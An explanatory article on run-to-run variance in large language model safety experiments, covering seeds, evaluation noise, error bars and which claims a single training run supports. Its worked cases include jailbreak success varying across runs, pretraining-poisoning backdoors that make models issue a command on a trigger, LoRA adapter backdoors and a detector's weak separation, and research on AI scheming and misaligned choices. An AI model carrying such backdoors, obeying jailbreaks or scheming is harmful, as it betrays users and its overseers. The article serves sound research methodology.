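# Single training runs and variance in expensive large-model safety experiments

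## Training runs, random seeds and the sources of variation

A training run is one complete execution of the procedure that produces a machine-learning model. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, one run can occupy hundreds of processors for days, so researchers who compare versions of such a model for safety or security often train each version only once. Training also involves random choices, so a second run of the same procedure gives a somewhat different model, and the two can score differently on the same safety test. How much researchers can conclude from a single run depends on the size of this run-to-run variation, which they cannot measure from that run alone.

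A team that wants to know whether filtering its training text makes a model safer might train one model on the unfiltered text and one on the filtered text, then give both the same few thousand harmful requests. If the first model refuses 80% of them and the second 84%, crediting the filter with the four-point difference assumes that a second model trained on the unfiltered text would also refuse 80%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, likens repeating the training on the same data to measuring one object twice to find out how precise a ruler is. In the closest published match to the team's case, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) estimate that one model's result typically differs by about 3.4 points from the average for models trained on the same data, so a four-point gap between two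 single models would be unremarkable.

### From a recipe to a model

The recipe consists of the data, architecture and training settings that the team chooses in advance. Training starts with random values for the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm feeds the network a very large corpus in batches and changes the weights slightly after each batch so that the network better predicts the next piece of text. The resulting base model can continue text, but nobody has yet trained it to refuse anything. Post-training, a series of later and cheaper stages, turns it into an assistant. Chang and colleagues use two such stages, one on example conversations (including refusals of harmful requests) and one on pairs of better and worse answers.

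During a training run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. Researchers usually evaluate the last one. Scores vary even between neighbouring checkpoints late in a run, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes this checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise from the noise between runs.

A seed is a number that initializes a run's pseudo-random number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. Studies differ in which choices the seed controls, so "seed variance" may not be the same quantity in two papers. Chang and colleagues take their base models from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes, in which one seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. Their post-training seed sets only the order of the examples. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance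 in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models with a fixed data order and changed only the initial weights.

### What differs between two runs of one recipe

Different initial weights put two runs at different starting points. With a different data order, the network is in a different state when it processes each batch, so the batch changes the weights differently. Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, though Chang and colleagues disable it.

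The third source of variation is the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can differ between runs even when every seed is the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and for speed some of its operations combine the partial sums in whatever order they finish. Two runs from one seed can then differ in the last digits of a weight, and the difference grows because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

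Chang and colleagues measured how quickly identical training runs diverge. They started three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model from the same weights, with the same seed, code and settings. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed, by a few parts in a million. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%, and sharing a machine made little difference. One possible cause is the attention operation, which adds numbers in no fixed order when the software computes how to adjust the weights, but the experiment does not isolate it. A full-length rerun of an existing model with the same seed ended with weights 94% as far from the original's as the weights of two runs with different seeds are from each other. By contrast, repeating post-training from the same base model with the same seed moved the weights less than a fifth as far as changing the seed did.

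The evidence suggests that these sources do not each contribute a separate share of the variation, so fixing one of them, such as the data order, would remove little of it. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that benchmark scores still varied substantially when only the initial weights changed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaged the predictions of separately trained models, a method that benefits from differences between them, and got most of the gain by varying either the data order or the initial weights alone. Chang and colleagues also cite a result by Summers and Dinneen on image classifiers, in which changing a single bit of one initial weight produced about as much spread in final performance as any other source of randomness. Any one disturbance seems to be enough to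 change the course of training, and a second adds little. For most purposes it makes sense to treat "a new pretraining run" as one source of variation, regardless of which factor changed.

### What differs between two measurements of one model

A finished model's score changes between measurements even though its weights are fixed. This variation is evaluation noise. It comes partly from the choice of prompts, since a different few thousand harmful requests might be easier or harder overall, and partly from sampling, since a language model usually draws each next word from a probability distribution. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) re-evaluated unchanged checkpoints on mathematics problems with three sampling seeds. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30.

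*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the exact split. Suppose a test has $n$ prompts and the model answers each of them $K$ times. Write $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ for the variance of the model's expected score from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ for the average variance of its answers to one prompt. The variance of the test score is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{K}\right).$$

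More answers per prompt reduce only the second part, and more prompts reduce both.

The judge, a person or (more often) another model that labels each answer as a refusal or not, also introduces errors. Random errors average out over many prompts, but systematic errors don't, and error bars computed over prompts don't include them. Chang and colleagues' automatic judge put the average rate of non-refusal on jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals) at 53%, and a check against human labels lowered it to 28%. Such an error does little harm to a comparison between two models if it is equally large for both, but a study has to check that it is.

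### A model of the score

These sources fit into one equation. Let $y$ be the measured score of one post-trained model:

$$y = \mu + a + b + e.$$

Here $\mu$ is the recipe mean, the average over all the models that the recipe could have produced. The term $a$ is the effect of the particular pretraining run, $b$ the effect of the particular post-training run, and $e$ the evaluation noise. Each of the three averages zero over many repetitions. Their variances are $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and, for a test of $n$ prompts, $\sigma_e^2/n$. If the three are independent, the variances add:

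$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as the number of prompts grows. As an invented example, suppose the pretraining run typically shifts the refusal rate by 3 points and the post-training run by 1 point, and the true rate is about 80%, which makes $\sigma_e$ 40 points for a single prompt. With 400 prompts, the typical error of one model's score is $\sqrt{9+1+4}$, or 3.7 points. With 6,400 prompts it is 3.2 points, and with infinitely many it would be 3.16. The difference between two recipes, with one model each, has twice the variance, so its typical error cannot fall below about 4.5 points however many prompts are used, which is more than the team's four-point gap.

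A more detailed model would add a term for runs that do unusually well or badly on particular prompts. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) includes such a term in a study of agents that learn by trial and error, with mazes instead of prompts. A larger test shrinks this term but not the average difference between runs, which shrinks only with more runs.

To estimate the variance that a training stage contributes, a team has to repeat that stage. *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models trained in two stages, estimates the first stage's variance by varying that stage's seed and subtracting the variance that remains between repeats with identical seeds. For the later stage, it keeps one first-stage model, varies only the later seed and takes the variance observed. A team can estimate $\sigma_b^2$ in the same way by post-training one base model several times. But all the resulting models share one value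 of $a$, so their average converges to $\mu + a$, and the data can't separate $\mu$ from $a$.

The same thing happens in larger experiments with one run per condition. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models in 16 configurations, with different design choices switched on or off. With one seed per configuration, the statistical model had as many unknown coefficients as there were results, so it fitted them perfectly and left no residual for estimating noise. A standard workaround assumes that most of the design choices have no effect and estimates the noise from the spread of the estimated effects. This gave a typical error of 0.0102 per estimated effect (in units of prediction error). Repeated runs then showed that the result of a single run typically deviates from the mean by 0.0036. Each effect compares the average of eight runs with the average of the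 other eight, so its typical error with one seed is half of that, about 0.0018. The workaround therefore overstated the noise more than fivefold, which in this case erred on the side of caution.

### Error bars over prompts and error bars over runs

Three terms of elementary statistics carry much of the argument about single runs. The standard deviation describes how far individual results typically lie from their average. For results $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with average $\bar{x}$ it is

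$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{m-1}},$$

and for a single result the formula gives zero divided by zero. The standard error describes how far the *average* of $m$ independent results typically lies from the true mean, and equals $s/\sqrt{m}$. A 95% confidence interval is a range constructed so that, if one repeated the whole procedure many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For large samples it extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a refusal rate $p$ over $n$ prompts, that comes to $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

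The phrase "repeated the whole procedure" is ambiguous. It can mean drawing new prompts for the same model, which gives an interval over prompts, or training new models, which gives an interval over runs. In *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a blog post, Ted Sanders of OpenAI gives the example of a test with 150 questions, 10 answers to each and one trained model, and remarks that even "sample size" is ambiguous here. It is 1,500, 150 or 1, depending on what one wants to generalise to.

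Suppose the team had trained five models on the *unfiltered* text and tested each on 6,400 prompts. The numbers below are invented.

| Training run | Harmful requests refused | 95% interval over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 78.0–80.0% |
| 2 | 84% | 83.1–84.9% |
| 3 | 76% | 75.0–77.0% |
| 4 | 81% | 80.0–82.0% |
| 5 | 80% | 79.0–81.0% |

Each run's interval is about two points wide, but the scores span eight points. The average over the runs is 80%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points and a standard error of 1.3 points. Because five runs estimate the standard deviation only roughly, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.78, which gives a 95% interval over runs of 76.4–83.6%. If the team had trained only run 2, it would have published 84%, plus or minus one point, and the best estimate of the recipe mean, 80%, would lie well outside that range. Runs 5 and 2 also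 show the same gap as the opening example, even though no filter was involved.

Chang and colleagues tested whether two models agree more closely on which jailbreaks succeed if their pretraining runs share the initial weights and nothing else. The estimated gain was −0.001 on the correlation scale, with an interval over prompts from −0.008 to 0.007. When they recomputed the result leaving out one base model at a time, the standard error was 0.051. Judged by the interval over prompts alone, sharing the initial weights makes no difference, but with a standard error of 0.051, the study could have missed a moderate one. On the capability benchmarks that Madaan and colleagues studied, however, the spread over runs was mostly much smaller than the interval over prompts.

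An interval computed over several training runs omits the uncertainty that comes from how the data were produced. For this reason, the statistician Andrew Gelman, who advises replicating a computation from different starting points, regards the resulting spread as an approximate lower bound on the uncertainty. For example, five runs on one corpus do not show what results a different crawl of the web would have given.

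### What a second run costs

Madaan and colleagues used 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs for each of their ten pretraining runs. Each run took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or roughly 15,300 GPU-hours (Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000), and all ten took about 153,000. Evaluating one model on 13 benchmarks took 8 GPUs three and a half hours, or 28 GPU-hours, so a second pretraining run used about as much GPU time as 550 further evaluations. Computing an interval over prompts takes even less, since it needs only the answers that a single evaluation has already produced.

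Models with 1 billion parameters take less compute, but the stages rank in the same order. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours on H200s (a newer Nvidia GPU) for one pretraining run, about 30 for one post-training run, and just under 2 to generate and judge one model's answers. Sampling the pretraining term of the equation therefore takes about 25 times as much compute as sampling the post-training term. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of openly released models, put the computing cost of 25 seeds at about 10 million US dollars, and its developers trained one copy of each model instead.

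## Which claims a single training run can support

Suppose the team trains one model on the filtered text and finds that it refuses nearly every harmful request. The team could then make at least five different claims:

1. This model refuses harmful requests.
2. Training on the filtered text *can* produce a model that refuses them.
3. Training on the filtered text *usually* produces such a model.
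4. The filtered text gives safer models than the unfiltered text.
5. Filtering is a defence that holds: models trained this way withstand attacks.

A single run can establish claim 1 and, with good controls, claim 2. It is very weak evidence for claims 3 and 5. Its value for claim 4 depends on how much results vary between runs.

### Claims about one model

Run-to-run variation is irrelevant to a claim about one particular model. A company about to release a chat assistant will release one set of weights. Someone evaluating those weights may need more prompts or a better judge, but not a second training run.

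In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact, the model that researchers tested, from the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT, an earlier language model, and most published results came from a few released checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 new copies so that others could check which conclusions held for the procedure. The original BERT scored within the copies' range on most tasks, but it beat all 25 on one task and scored worse than them on a question-answering test. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of these discrepancies.

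A claim about one model needs new evidence once the developer retrains it. Chang and colleagues tested 91 jailbreak templates on each of their models. The same template was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. They conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming (a deliberate search for attacks that work).

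### Showing that a behaviour can arise

A single training run is enough to show that a recipe can produce a behaviour. The claim is only that the behaviour's probability is above zero, and one genuine occurrence establishes that, however much runs vary.

Many security results have this form. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on a corpus with a small share of planted documents, then post-trained them on clean data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. Here the behaviour was issuing one exact command. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the planted documents made up only 0.0005% of the corpus. For 14 of 1,000 triggered prompts, the finished model issued the command in at least one of 32 answers. It never did so on the same tasks without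 the trigger. If the trigger made no difference, the chance of all 14 cases falling on the triggered side would be about 1 in 16,000. This single run therefore shows that a share this small can leave a working backdoor, even if ten further runs produced none.

Controls are needed to show that the success is genuine. Hu and colleagues gave the triggered prompts to clean models, trained without any planted documents, to test whether the prompts alone could provoke the command. The clean models never issued it. They also gave the altered models prompts without the trigger, to test whether those models issued the command indiscriminately. After post-training, the altered models issued it in at most 0.06% of these answers. These results link the behaviour to the combination of planted documents and trigger.

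These results don't show how often a new run would acquire the backdoor. The clean control was also a single run per model size, but that hardly matters here because the command contains a specific web address that a clean model has presumably never seen. If the behaviour were lying to the user, clean models would also do it at some rate, which could vary between runs, and testing one clean model would estimate that rate poorly.

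More repetitions don't make up for a missing control. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. One such event would be enough evidence that apes can combine words into new meanings if chance and human cues could not explain it, but nobody had ruled those out. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. The paper also distinguishes capability (what a system can do) from propensity (what it tends to do). A controlled success is good evidence of capability, but a claim about propensity requires measuring how often the behavior occurs.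 If the claim is about a training recipe, the behavior has to be measured across training runs as well as prompts.

### How often it arises, and whether a defence holds

If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of all runs of a recipe, the chance that $k$ independent runs all show it is $p^k$. The one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/k}.$$

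| Runs, all with the same outcome | Lower bound on that outcome's probability | Upper bound on the probability of the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |

Even in its weakest sense, "usually" takes at least five runs, because five successes without a failure are the fewest that put the lower bound on the probability of success above one half. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten Pythia models at each of five sizes could continue a repeated sequence. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size could do so by the end of training, which supports a probability of at least 74% at each size. At smaller sizes, some seeds produced models that learned the task and others produced models that never did,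 so a single run could have suggested either conclusion.

The right-hand column applies to defences. A defence that held in one run may still fail in up to 95% of runs, and one that held in three out of three may fail in up to 63%. These are upper limits based on the data alone, and a researcher with other good reasons to expect consistent training can reasonably believe the failure rate is much lower. One successful attack is enough for a paper to refute the claim that a defence always holds, but one successful defence isn't enough to establish it. The defence has also been tested only against the attacks that the researchers tried, and Chang and colleagues' results show that the most effective attack often changes with the pretraining run.

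A few clean runs can show little about how well a backdoor detector works. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examined adapters, small sets of extra weights that users download and add to an existing model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a statistic computed from the weights perfectly separated 30 tampered adapters from 4 clean ones. Zero false alarms on four clean adapters would normally be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 53%. Even that bound is too optimistic here, because Lelle set the alarm threshold so that none of those four would exceed it. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the separation fell from 1.00 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, because the seed affected the weights more than the tampering did.

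### Comparing two recipes

Suppose two recipes each have a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs has twice the variance, so its standard deviation is 4.2 points, and 95% of the differences between two runs of the *same* recipe fall within 8.3 points (1.96 standard deviations). A gap below about 8 points is therefore unremarkable. If one recipe really is 4 points safer, comparing one run of each will still rank them in the wrong order about 17% of the time.

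Chang and colleagues found a somewhat higher rate of disagreement. They ranked pairs of data recipes by how often the models complied with jailbreaks, first using one model per recipe and then the average of all six of its models. The two rankings disagreed in 23.4% of comparisons. The recipe averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the same as the error of a single model, which means many of the true differences between recipes were small.

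The usual significance test on two trained models, like a confidence interval over prompts, applies to those models and not to the methods that produced them. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained 100,000 models with the same code and settings for each of seven text-labelling tasks. They divided the models for each task into two groups and tested pairs across the groups at the 5% level. Because the method was the same, a valid comparison of methods should have found a significant difference in at most 5% of pairs, but they found one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. When they compared the best of 50 runs from each group, chosen on separate development data, they still found false differences in 9% to 29% of comparisons.

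*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that using the same seed for both methods doesn't solve the problem either, since a seed can happen to suit one method. Starting both conditions from the same pretrained checkpoint, which Sellam and colleagues call a paired design, is more useful because it can cancel much of the pretraining run's effect. But with only one checkpoint, the team still can't tell whether the intervention would work on another.

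### When a large effect needs no repetition

If the standard deviation is 3 points per run, a gap of 40 points between two single runs is more than nine times the typical error of a difference, and a second run would be a waste of money. This conclusion depends on knowing the standard deviation. Two single runs always differ by some amount, and comparing them can't show whether that amount is large for the recipes in question, so the standard deviation has to be estimated from other, quite similar runs.

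The spread between seeds can differ greatly even between similar training setups. Hu and colleagues' main experiments trained three seeds per condition. With the more effective trigger and document design, the final attack success rate ranged from 88% to 97% at 4 billion parameters and from 24% to 84% at 1.7 billion. Using the larger models' spread as an estimate for the smaller ones would have understated it almost sevenfold. Part of the reason is the scoring, which counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 answers contains the command and so pushes high rates towards 100%. Counted per answer, the same three 4-billion-parameter models ranged from 37% to 62%. The spread changed even more abruptly in Lelle's adapters, where the standard deviation of attack success over three seeds was 22 points with 22 tampered training examples and 2 points with 23. With only three seeds each, some of that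 difference may be luck.

The argument fails altogether when outcomes are close to all-or-nothing. If a recipe produces the behaviour fully with probability $p$ and otherwise not at all, two of its runs differ by 100 points with probability $2p(1-p)$, which reaches one half at $p = 0.5$. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored near 0% because it never learned the answer format, and another scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. At 5%, most models failed to learn the format, and above 20%, all 80 learned it. The split appeared only when the share of questions was in a middle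 range, and one run cannot show whether a recipe lies in such a range.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, three 4-billion-parameter models from the same condition had attack success rates between 1.3% and 85.0% immediately after pretraining. If the team had labeled two of these models as different conditions and compared them, it could have reported an effect as large as 84 percentage points where there was none.

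Repeating training runs can remove the need to borrow a variance estimate from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues compared two designs of planted documents at 4 billion parameters, with three runs each. The final success rates were 88–97% for one design and 1–6% for the other. If the designs were equivalent, the chance that all three runs of the favoured design would beat all three of the other would be 1 in 20, however much results varied between runs. With one run each, the chance would be 1 in 2.

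### Trends over several single runs

Teams that can't afford repeats often train one model at each of several sizes, or with each of several doses of an intervention. A steady rise is some evidence that the effect replicates, because each additional run could have broken the pattern. If size had no effect, $k$ results would fall in the predicted order with probability $1/k!$, which is 1 in 6 for three sizes and 1 in 120 for five. The scatter around a fitted curve also gives a rough estimate of run-to-run variation, if the curve has the right shape.

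A trend across single runs is more reliable when its steps are large relative to the spread between runs. Hu and colleagues report the average and range of three runs at each of three sizes, which is enough to work out the individual results. Choosing one run per size gives 27 possible series. For the more effective trigger, the average success rates were 13%, 52% and 93%, and 24 of the 27 series rise at both steps. For the weaker trigger, the averages rise from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%, but only 9 of the 27 series rise at both steps, so a team with one run per size would probably have missed the trend.

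Hu and colleagues used single runs when they varied the dose for the weaker trigger. The final success rate was 20.0% when planted documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. They attribute the rise at the lowest dose to single-seed noise. This is plausible, but without repeats they can't distinguish noise from a real irregularity. The large drop from the highest dose is better supported, since all three models trained at that dose scored at least 3.8%.

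A trend is much weaker evidence if the researchers chose its direction after seeing the results, or if all the models come from one base model and so share its peculiarities.

Single runs show the direction of a trend more reliably than its shape. Lelle first trained one adapter at each of six doses of tampered examples and found almost no attack success at doses up to 10 and complete success at 25 and 50. A sudden threshold could have produced these results, but so could a gradual rise with a large spread between seeds. Lelle then trained three seeds at every dose from 15 to 24, and average success rose unevenly from 31% to 94%.

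Zhao and colleagues explain how a gradual change can look like a sudden jump when each model size is trained only once. They trained small models of increasing size on counting and addition, with hundreds of seeds. At intermediate sizes, the runs fell into a successful and an unsuccessful group, and the share of successes mostly grew gradually with size. With one run per size, performance jumps where the runs switch from the unsuccessful group to the successful one, so some seeds gave a smooth trend and others a sudden breakthrough. Researchers often use the same seed number at every size, but this does not make the runs comparable, because the same number produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes.

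## How authors justify reporting one run

Authors who train each condition once tend to give one of four reasons: a second run costs too much, earlier work found training stable across seeds, the compute was more useful elsewhere, or other papers do the same. Only the appeal to stability addresses how much a second run's results might differ from the first, while the other reasons explain why the authors didn't measure that difference.

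### Cost

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves as an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The unfiltered model was trained on ordinary web text, and the filtered model on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other. Each model answered 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer one aligned and one misaligned action. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

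One such run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Tice and colleagues write that "resource constraints prevent experiments across multiple random seeds", and few academic teams could have repeated runs of that size. But the compute required doesn't show how much the results would vary, and only part of the work required that much. The first stage of post-training used about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), compared with 550 billion for the base model. For some further variants, the team trained a finished base model on only 1 billion more tokens, which would take roughly 36 GPU-hours at the same compute per token. Repeating either stage with a new seed would have taken about 1% or less of the compute for a base model, though it would not have measured the variation from pretraining.

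The cost also depends on the model size the authors chose. The money for one of these runs would have covered roughly 25 pretraining runs of Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models. Models that small may be too weak to make sense of the questions. That would be a good reason to train larger ones, but it is separate from cost, and the authors would need to provide evidence for it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked at the same scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text on dual-use biology from the pretraining data and tested whether the resulting models lacked that knowledge, even after an attacker trained them further on such text. Their list of released models has one base model, and therefore one seed, for each of six filtering conditions, including no filtering. The list also has four checkpoints from the end of the main pretraining stage, so the six models probably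 branch from four pretraining runs.

The error bars in *Deep Ignorance* show variation across repeated attacks on a fixed model. O'Brien and colleagues ran each prompt-based attack three times and each fine-tuning attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training only small adapters. The error bars therefore support claims about the released models much better than claims about what filtering would do in a new training run.

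The two papers are also not fully independent, because Tice and colleagues used a *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint as their unfiltered baseline. This saved them a training run, but it makes the comparisons with unfiltered data in both papers depend on the same pretraining run. If that run was unusual, both sets of comparisons are skewed.

### Stability across seeds

Tice and colleagues add that "LLM training dynamics are surprisingly stable across seeds". They cite two studies, including PolyPythias, in which van der Wal and colleagues repeated the pretraining of small models. If this is right and carries over to the quantity that Tice and colleagues measured, it is the best of the four reasons, because a small spread between runs would make a second run unnecessary.

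A model can be stable on one measure and unstable on another. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, studied whether keeping groups of rows in a model's weight matrices at right angles to each other helps pretraining. They trained most configurations with three seeds and measured the loss, the average error in predicting held-out text, in thousandths ("milli-loss"). On C4, the web corpus used for training, the three runs of a 360-million-parameter configuration differed by less than 3 milli-loss in the main comparison. On computer code, mathematical text and scientific papers, runs of one configuration differed by 60 to 100 milli-loss, which a team that checked only the C4 loss would have missed.

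Safety tests probably resemble the code and the scientific papers more closely, because they too measure behaviour that most of the training data doesn't closely determine. Results on small models support this view, since Baherwani and colleagues found model sizes at which some seeds learned a task and others never did. Stable average loss or benchmark scores are therefore only weak evidence that a misalignment rate is stable.

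Tice and colleagues treat seeds differently in another part of the paper. Models trained on the well-behaved documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average over seven capability benchmarks. One explanation they offer is that adding the documents reshuffled the data, which may cause scores to fluctuate. They then concede that "the cost of pretraining restricts our ability to quantify natural variation across seeds", again citing van der Wal and colleagues. They therefore treat seed variation as a possible explanation for this unwelcome drop, but as a minor concern for the welcome 36-point gap. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since it would take far more noise to explain a gap of 36 points than a gap of 4, but readers have to judge the effect of seed variation separately for each claim.

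### Which claims of *Alignment Pretraining* this protects

Two single runs of the same recipe will differ by up to 2.77 run-to-run standard deviations 95% of the time. Dividing a reported gap by 2.77 therefore gives the standard deviation above which the gap would fall within that range. The table lists this threshold for the main comparisons with the unfiltered model. The first three rows cover misaligned choices by base models on the main set of questions, and the last covers average capability after post-training.

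| Model | Its score | Unfiltered model | Gap in points | Unremarkable if the standard deviation exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 45% | 36 | 13 points |
| Filtered | 31% | 45% | 14 | 5 points |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 45% | 6 | 2 points |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs, capability | 45% | 49% | 4 | 1.4 points |

Nobody has measured the standard deviation for this test. Chang and colleagues' figure of 3.4 points comes from smaller models and a different behaviour, so it is only a rough guide. By that guide, the claim about well-behaved AIs holds, the claim about filtering probably holds, and the 6-point increase from documents about misbehaving AIs could easily be due to chance.

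Tice and colleagues further support their main claim with two more models, which saw the documents depicting good behavior only late in training. Misalignment fell in those models too. Both started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the unfiltered model, so the quirks of that run mostly cancel out in the comparison. It is very unlikely that all three models ended up so far from the baseline by chance.

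The opposite claim, that training on documents about misbehaving AIs makes a model worse, is less secure. On a second set of 1,503 questions, for which the team had generated no synthetic documents, the model trained on such documents throughout and the unfiltered model both scored 40%. After post-training, the first model chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. They could be right, but an unlucky baseline or a lucky run would produce the same result. The variants that received these documents late are better evidence for the claim, because their misalignment, measured before post-training, rose more clearly.

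Single runs don't justify some of the closer rankings. Tice and colleagues describe the model that saw the well-behaved documents throughout as performing best. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only at the very end. With one run each, a two-point difference can't support a recommendation about when to add the documents.

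The claim that the method reduces capability only slightly is also uncertain, because noise between runs could hide a real loss as easily as create a false one. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the model trained with documents throughout fell from 85% to 74%, while the two late variants scored 83%. The larger drop might come from training on ten times as much synthetic text or from chance variation, since this model had its own pretraining run. The filtered model also had its own run and lost only 2 points, which is some evidence, though not conclusive, against chance as the explanation.

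Tice and colleagues don't repeat their runs, but they do report results for eight prompt variations (four format wordings, each with both answer orders) and for checkpoints from the last part of base-model training. The prompt variations show that the 36-point gap isn't an artefact of formatting, and the checkpoints show how the result developed within each run. But all the measurements for a given model come from the same pretraining run, so the error bars cover only part of $e$ in the equation for a model's score and leave out $a$ and $b$.

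### More conditions instead of more seeds

Tice and colleagues say they trained several weaker models, rather than fewer models capable of more advanced misbehaviour, to cover more kinds of data. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on a biology benchmark and put the remaining compute into further filtering experiments. Both statements express a preference for breadth, though neither is strictly about seeds. There is a reasonable statistical case for this preference, because when conditions overlap, an extra condition can partly substitute for a repeat run.

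In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, four models combine a strong or weak filter in the main pretraining stage with a strong or weak filter in the final stage. Each averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% on the two biology tests, against 39.7% for the unfiltered model. None of the four is an exact repeat of another, but their similar results make it unlikely that the reduction came from one lucky run. The same holds for a side effect on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The models with the weak final filter scored 54.1% and 51.8%, and those with the strong one scored 47.3% and 48.9%, so the weak final filter scored higher whichever filter was used in the main stage.

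Testing many conditions once each helps only with claims about what several of them have in common. It can't show which of the four filters is best, because their averages differ by about one point and each comes from a single run. Adding more filters also wouldn't reduce the error in the baseline, since all the comparisons subtract the same unfiltered score. A team with money for one more run would often learn more from a second baseline run than from another treatment.

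### Tuning instead of more seeds

In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) trained each configuration with one seed because, given the cost, they "prioritize allocating our computational budget to hyperparameter tuning" (finding good settings, such as the size of each training step). The paper is not about safety but about pretraining over slow internet connections, where many copies of a model train in parallel and exchange small parts of their weights.

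This argument has merit. A badly tuned baseline makes a new method seem better than it is, and repeating the baseline run makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found such an error when they re-examined earlier work. In the released code for a method called POET, the standard algorithm used as the baseline stored its numbers at low precision. Higher precision improved the baseline by 149 milli-loss and reduced POET's advantage from 31 milli-loss to 9. Both changes are much larger than the differences between seeds, which are a few milli-loss.

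However, tuning with one seed also introduces bias. If several settings are about equally good, the search picks whichever had the luckiest run, and the reported score includes that luck. For five equally good settings, the best of five single runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above what a new run would give. *SPICE* used a search grid of 54 combinations for its smallest model, which has 134 million parameters. A baseline with fewer settings to tune benefits less from this luck. The remedy is to retrain the chosen setting with new seeds, which adds two runs to a search of up to 54. Hu, Zhang and colleagues took this approach, searching with one seed and then training the chosen setting with three. In one case, the setting that scored best with the search seed did not have the best three-seed average, although the two settings were almost tied.

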